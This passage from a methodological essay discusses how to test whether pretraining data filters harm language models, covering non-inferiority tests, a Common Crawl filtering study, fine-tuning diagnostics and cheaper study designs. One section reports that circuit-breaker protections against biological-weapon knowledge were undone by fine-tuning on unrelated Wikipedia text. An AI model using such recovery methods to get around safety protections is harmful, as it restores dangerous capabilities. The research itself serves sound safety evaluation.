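Finding no significant drop does not show that the drop is small. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, points out that a non-significant result can mean either that the methods are equivalent or that the test is too weak to tell them apart.

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the developer. In clinical trials, researchers use it to show that a new treatment is not worse than the standard one by more than a fixed amount, called the margin, as *Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Tests in A Sequential Multiple-Assignment Randomized Trial (SMART)* (2017) explains. Let Δ be the unfiltered model's score on a slice minus the filtered model's, and m the largest loss that the developer would accept. The test starts from the assumption that the damage is unacceptable:

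H₀: Δ ≥ m

The developer fixes m before seeing any results, then computes the 95% interval for Δ. If the upper end of the interval is below m, the developer can reject H₀ and claim that the loss is acceptable. Otherwise the test has not shown that the loss is acceptable, even if the measured drop is small.

The next table gives three invented results with a margin of 5 points. Both models answer the same questions and disagree on 20% of them.

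| Questions | Measured drop | 95% interval | Significant drop? | Loss of 5 points excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.0 | −3.2 to 9.2 | No | No |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | −0.8 to 4.8 | No | Yes |
| 3,000 | 1.8 | 0.2 to 3.4 | Yes | Yes |

A developer could truthfully report "no significant drop" from the 200-question test, even though the model might have lost 9 points. The 3,000-question test is the most reassuring of the three, even though it shows a significant drop.

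These intervals account for randomly flipped answers but not for a run that came out worse across a whole slice. If such shifts have a standard deviation of 0.9 points per run, a rough estimate from the BLiMP scores, the interval for the 1,000-question test widens to between −1.7 and 5.7 points and no longer excludes a loss of 5 points. More questions would not remove this part of the uncertainty. The developer would need more runs, or would have to use smaller models to estimate the size of the shifts.

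The margin should reflect what matters to users. A 5-point loss on obscure sports results might be tolerable, while a 1-point loss on drug doses might not. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, used a 2-point margin for accuracy and noted that its paired comparisons were not precise enough to support a smaller one. That disclosure is honest, but a developer who lets the test's precision set the margin may accept a harmful loss. Smaller margins need many more questions. If the filter did no damage, a test would need about 625 shared questions for an 80% chance of passing at a 5-point margin, and about 3,900 at a 2-point margin.

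A developer who claims that every slice passes does not need a stricter threshold for each one, because a single failure disproves the claim. But if each of 20 independent slices has an 80% chance of passing when the filter is harmless, all 20 will pass only about 1% of the time. The developer should therefore report the interval for each slice instead of a single pass or fail result for all of them, or make each test much larger.

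### Common Crawl with and without its filters

Mohri and colleagues made one of the most thorough comparisons of filtered and unfiltered data, though their filters selected for quality, not safety. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most pretraining corpora, and made five filtered versions. The mildest filter kept pages with at least two common English words, which left 50% of the tokens. The strictest, the full pipeline behind DCLM-Baseline, left 2%.

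For each version, they trained models of several sizes for many different numbers of steps, repeating the text as needed. They then compared the best result that each dataset could produce:

L*(D) = min over M and N of loss(D, M, N)

where D is the dataset, M the number of parameters and N the number of training steps. This avoids a common unfairness, since a single size and training length could happen to suit one dataset. They also tuned weight decay, a setting that limits overfitting, because small datasets need many repetitions.

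The researchers measured loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a set of machine-written educational texts, and averaged the three. At 15 million parameters, models trained on unfiltered text seemed unlikely ever to reach a lower loss than models trained on four of the five filtered versions. At 330 million parameters and above, models trained on unfiltered text had a lower loss than those trained on any filtered version, given enough training. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a model with 1 billion parameters trained on the unfiltered sample. Large enough models even improved when trained on extra documents with randomly ordered words.

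Models trained on unfiltered data did better even though two of the three test corpora, C4 and FineWeb-Edu, are filtered, which should favour models trained on filtered data. But these tests also hide any benefit to dialect and sexual-health writing. C4's word list had already removed much of that writing, and averaging over three general corpora would dilute what remained.

Mohri and colleagues found that a filter that helped small models hurt larger ones trained on the same sample. This is a useful warning about method, but it does not show that safety filters do hidden damage. The models read a small dataset many times, and the filters removed at least half of the text. Developers with far more text than they can use still benefit from quality filters. By extrapolation, training on the unfiltered archive of 240 trillion tokens would beat training on a filtered version, RefinedWeb, at about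 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times the study's estimate for the largest current pretraining runs.

### Later fine-tuning as a diagnostic

Fine-tuning can show whether a filtered model lacks some knowledge or has it but does not show it, as long as the fine-tuning text does not contain the answers. Suppose a filtered model does badly on questions about sports events that Covid stopped. A researcher could fine-tune both the filtered and unfiltered models on half of the questions and test them on the other half. This would teach the models the format and the kind of answer expected, but not the answers to the test questions. If the filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one, it probably knew the answers already.

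O'Brien and colleagues saw both outcomes when they fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological weapons. Models protected only with circuit breaking soon recovered the suppressed knowledge, so they must have had it all along. The filtered models did not improve.

Fine-tuning on the missing subject is harder to interpret, because a model can learn the material in the process. The filtered models still lagged behind after 305 million tokens of such text. This suggests they were missing a great deal, but *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) cautions that slow relearning in these models may not be due only to missing information.

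*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), a paper from the data company DatologyAI, shows how much later training can recover. The researchers took 300 million tokens each of chemistry text, symbolic music and mathematical proofs. They trained some 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens of general text and others on a mix with up to 5% from one of these subjects. They then fine-tuned every model on the subject until its loss on unseen text stopped falling. The models that had met the subject in pretraining still finished ahead:

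| Subject | Lower final loss | Pretraining tokens saved | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40× | 23% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56× | 133% |
| Symbolic music | 2.0% | 1.75× | 81% |

A filtered model that is taught its missing subject only in fine-tuning resembles the models that finished behind. The remaining gap looks small as a percentage of loss but large as a multiple of training compute. The researchers attribute the smaller effect for chemistry to its closeness to ordinary web text, which is encouraging for subjects whose basics also appear in text that passes the filter. However, a model could learn such a subject quickly, so a gap that closes after training on the subject does not prove that the model already knew it.

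### When a full twin costs too much

Developers who can't afford a second full-sized model can train filtered and unfiltered pairs of small models at several sizes. Rathi and Radford trained their models of up to 521 million parameters on two GPUs and the larger ones on eight. Mohri and colleagues used a little over 20,000 H200 hours for all their experiments, about as many chip-hours as Tice and colleagues used for a single run on older chips.

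Developers should look at how the gap on each slice changes with model size, rather than rely on the gap at one size. Mohri and colleagues would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had stopped at 15 million parameters. The unfiltered models also need to perform well enough for a loss to show. In early experiments, Rathi and Radford found that even models with 1.8 billion parameters did poorly on medical tests after training on general web text, so they switched to an educational corpus.

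Researchers can get the missing estimate of noise from the *PolyPythias* models, which are public and include ten seeds at each size. They can run a new dialect or fiction test on all of these models and see how far the scores spread, without training any themselves. The spread may be different in larger models.

Another option is to take a late checkpoint and continue training one copy on the original data and another on the changed data. This reduces noise because the copies share most of their training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took a 1.6-billion-parameter model 90% of the way through training and finished it three times, each time on different text. The averages over ten benchmarks were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, but scores on a common-sense test ranged from 63.1 to 64.8.

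Branching from a shared checkpoint suits changes that developers make late in training, such as adding documents about well-behaved AI systems. The shortest late insertion by Tice and colleagues added a billion tokens. If compute is proportional to tokens, repeating it with about 4 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning would take roughly 180 H100 hours. Ten repeats would together use less than a tenth of the compute of a full run and could show whether the 6-point fall on MMLU was a chance result of post-training.

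If a developer plans to filter from the start of training, a branch is likely to understate the damage, because the model has already seen the unwanted text and similar harmless text for nine tenths of its training. Rathi and Radford's evidence that filtering has most of its effect early also supports this. A loss in a branch is therefore a serious warning, though finding no loss is only weak evidence that the filter does no damage.

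### Pairs that anyone can test

Outside researchers can start without training a model, because O'Brien and colleagues and Tice and colleagues have both released their 6.9-billion-parameter models. With O'Brien and colleagues' models, the most direct way to test filtering is to compare the unfiltered model with the one whose data was filtered with the blocklist in both training stages. Good topics to test are reporting on the pandemic, veterinary medicine and plague fiction. With Tice and colleagues' models, researchers can compare the unfiltered model with the one trained without discussion of AI, using questions about ordinary computing and science fiction.

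The two unfiltered models share a pretraining checkpoint, so comparing their base versions would also show how much a different midtraining mix alone can change the score on a slice. If it changed the score for knowledge of science fiction by 3 points, a 3-point gap between a filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart would be weak evidence that the filter caused it.
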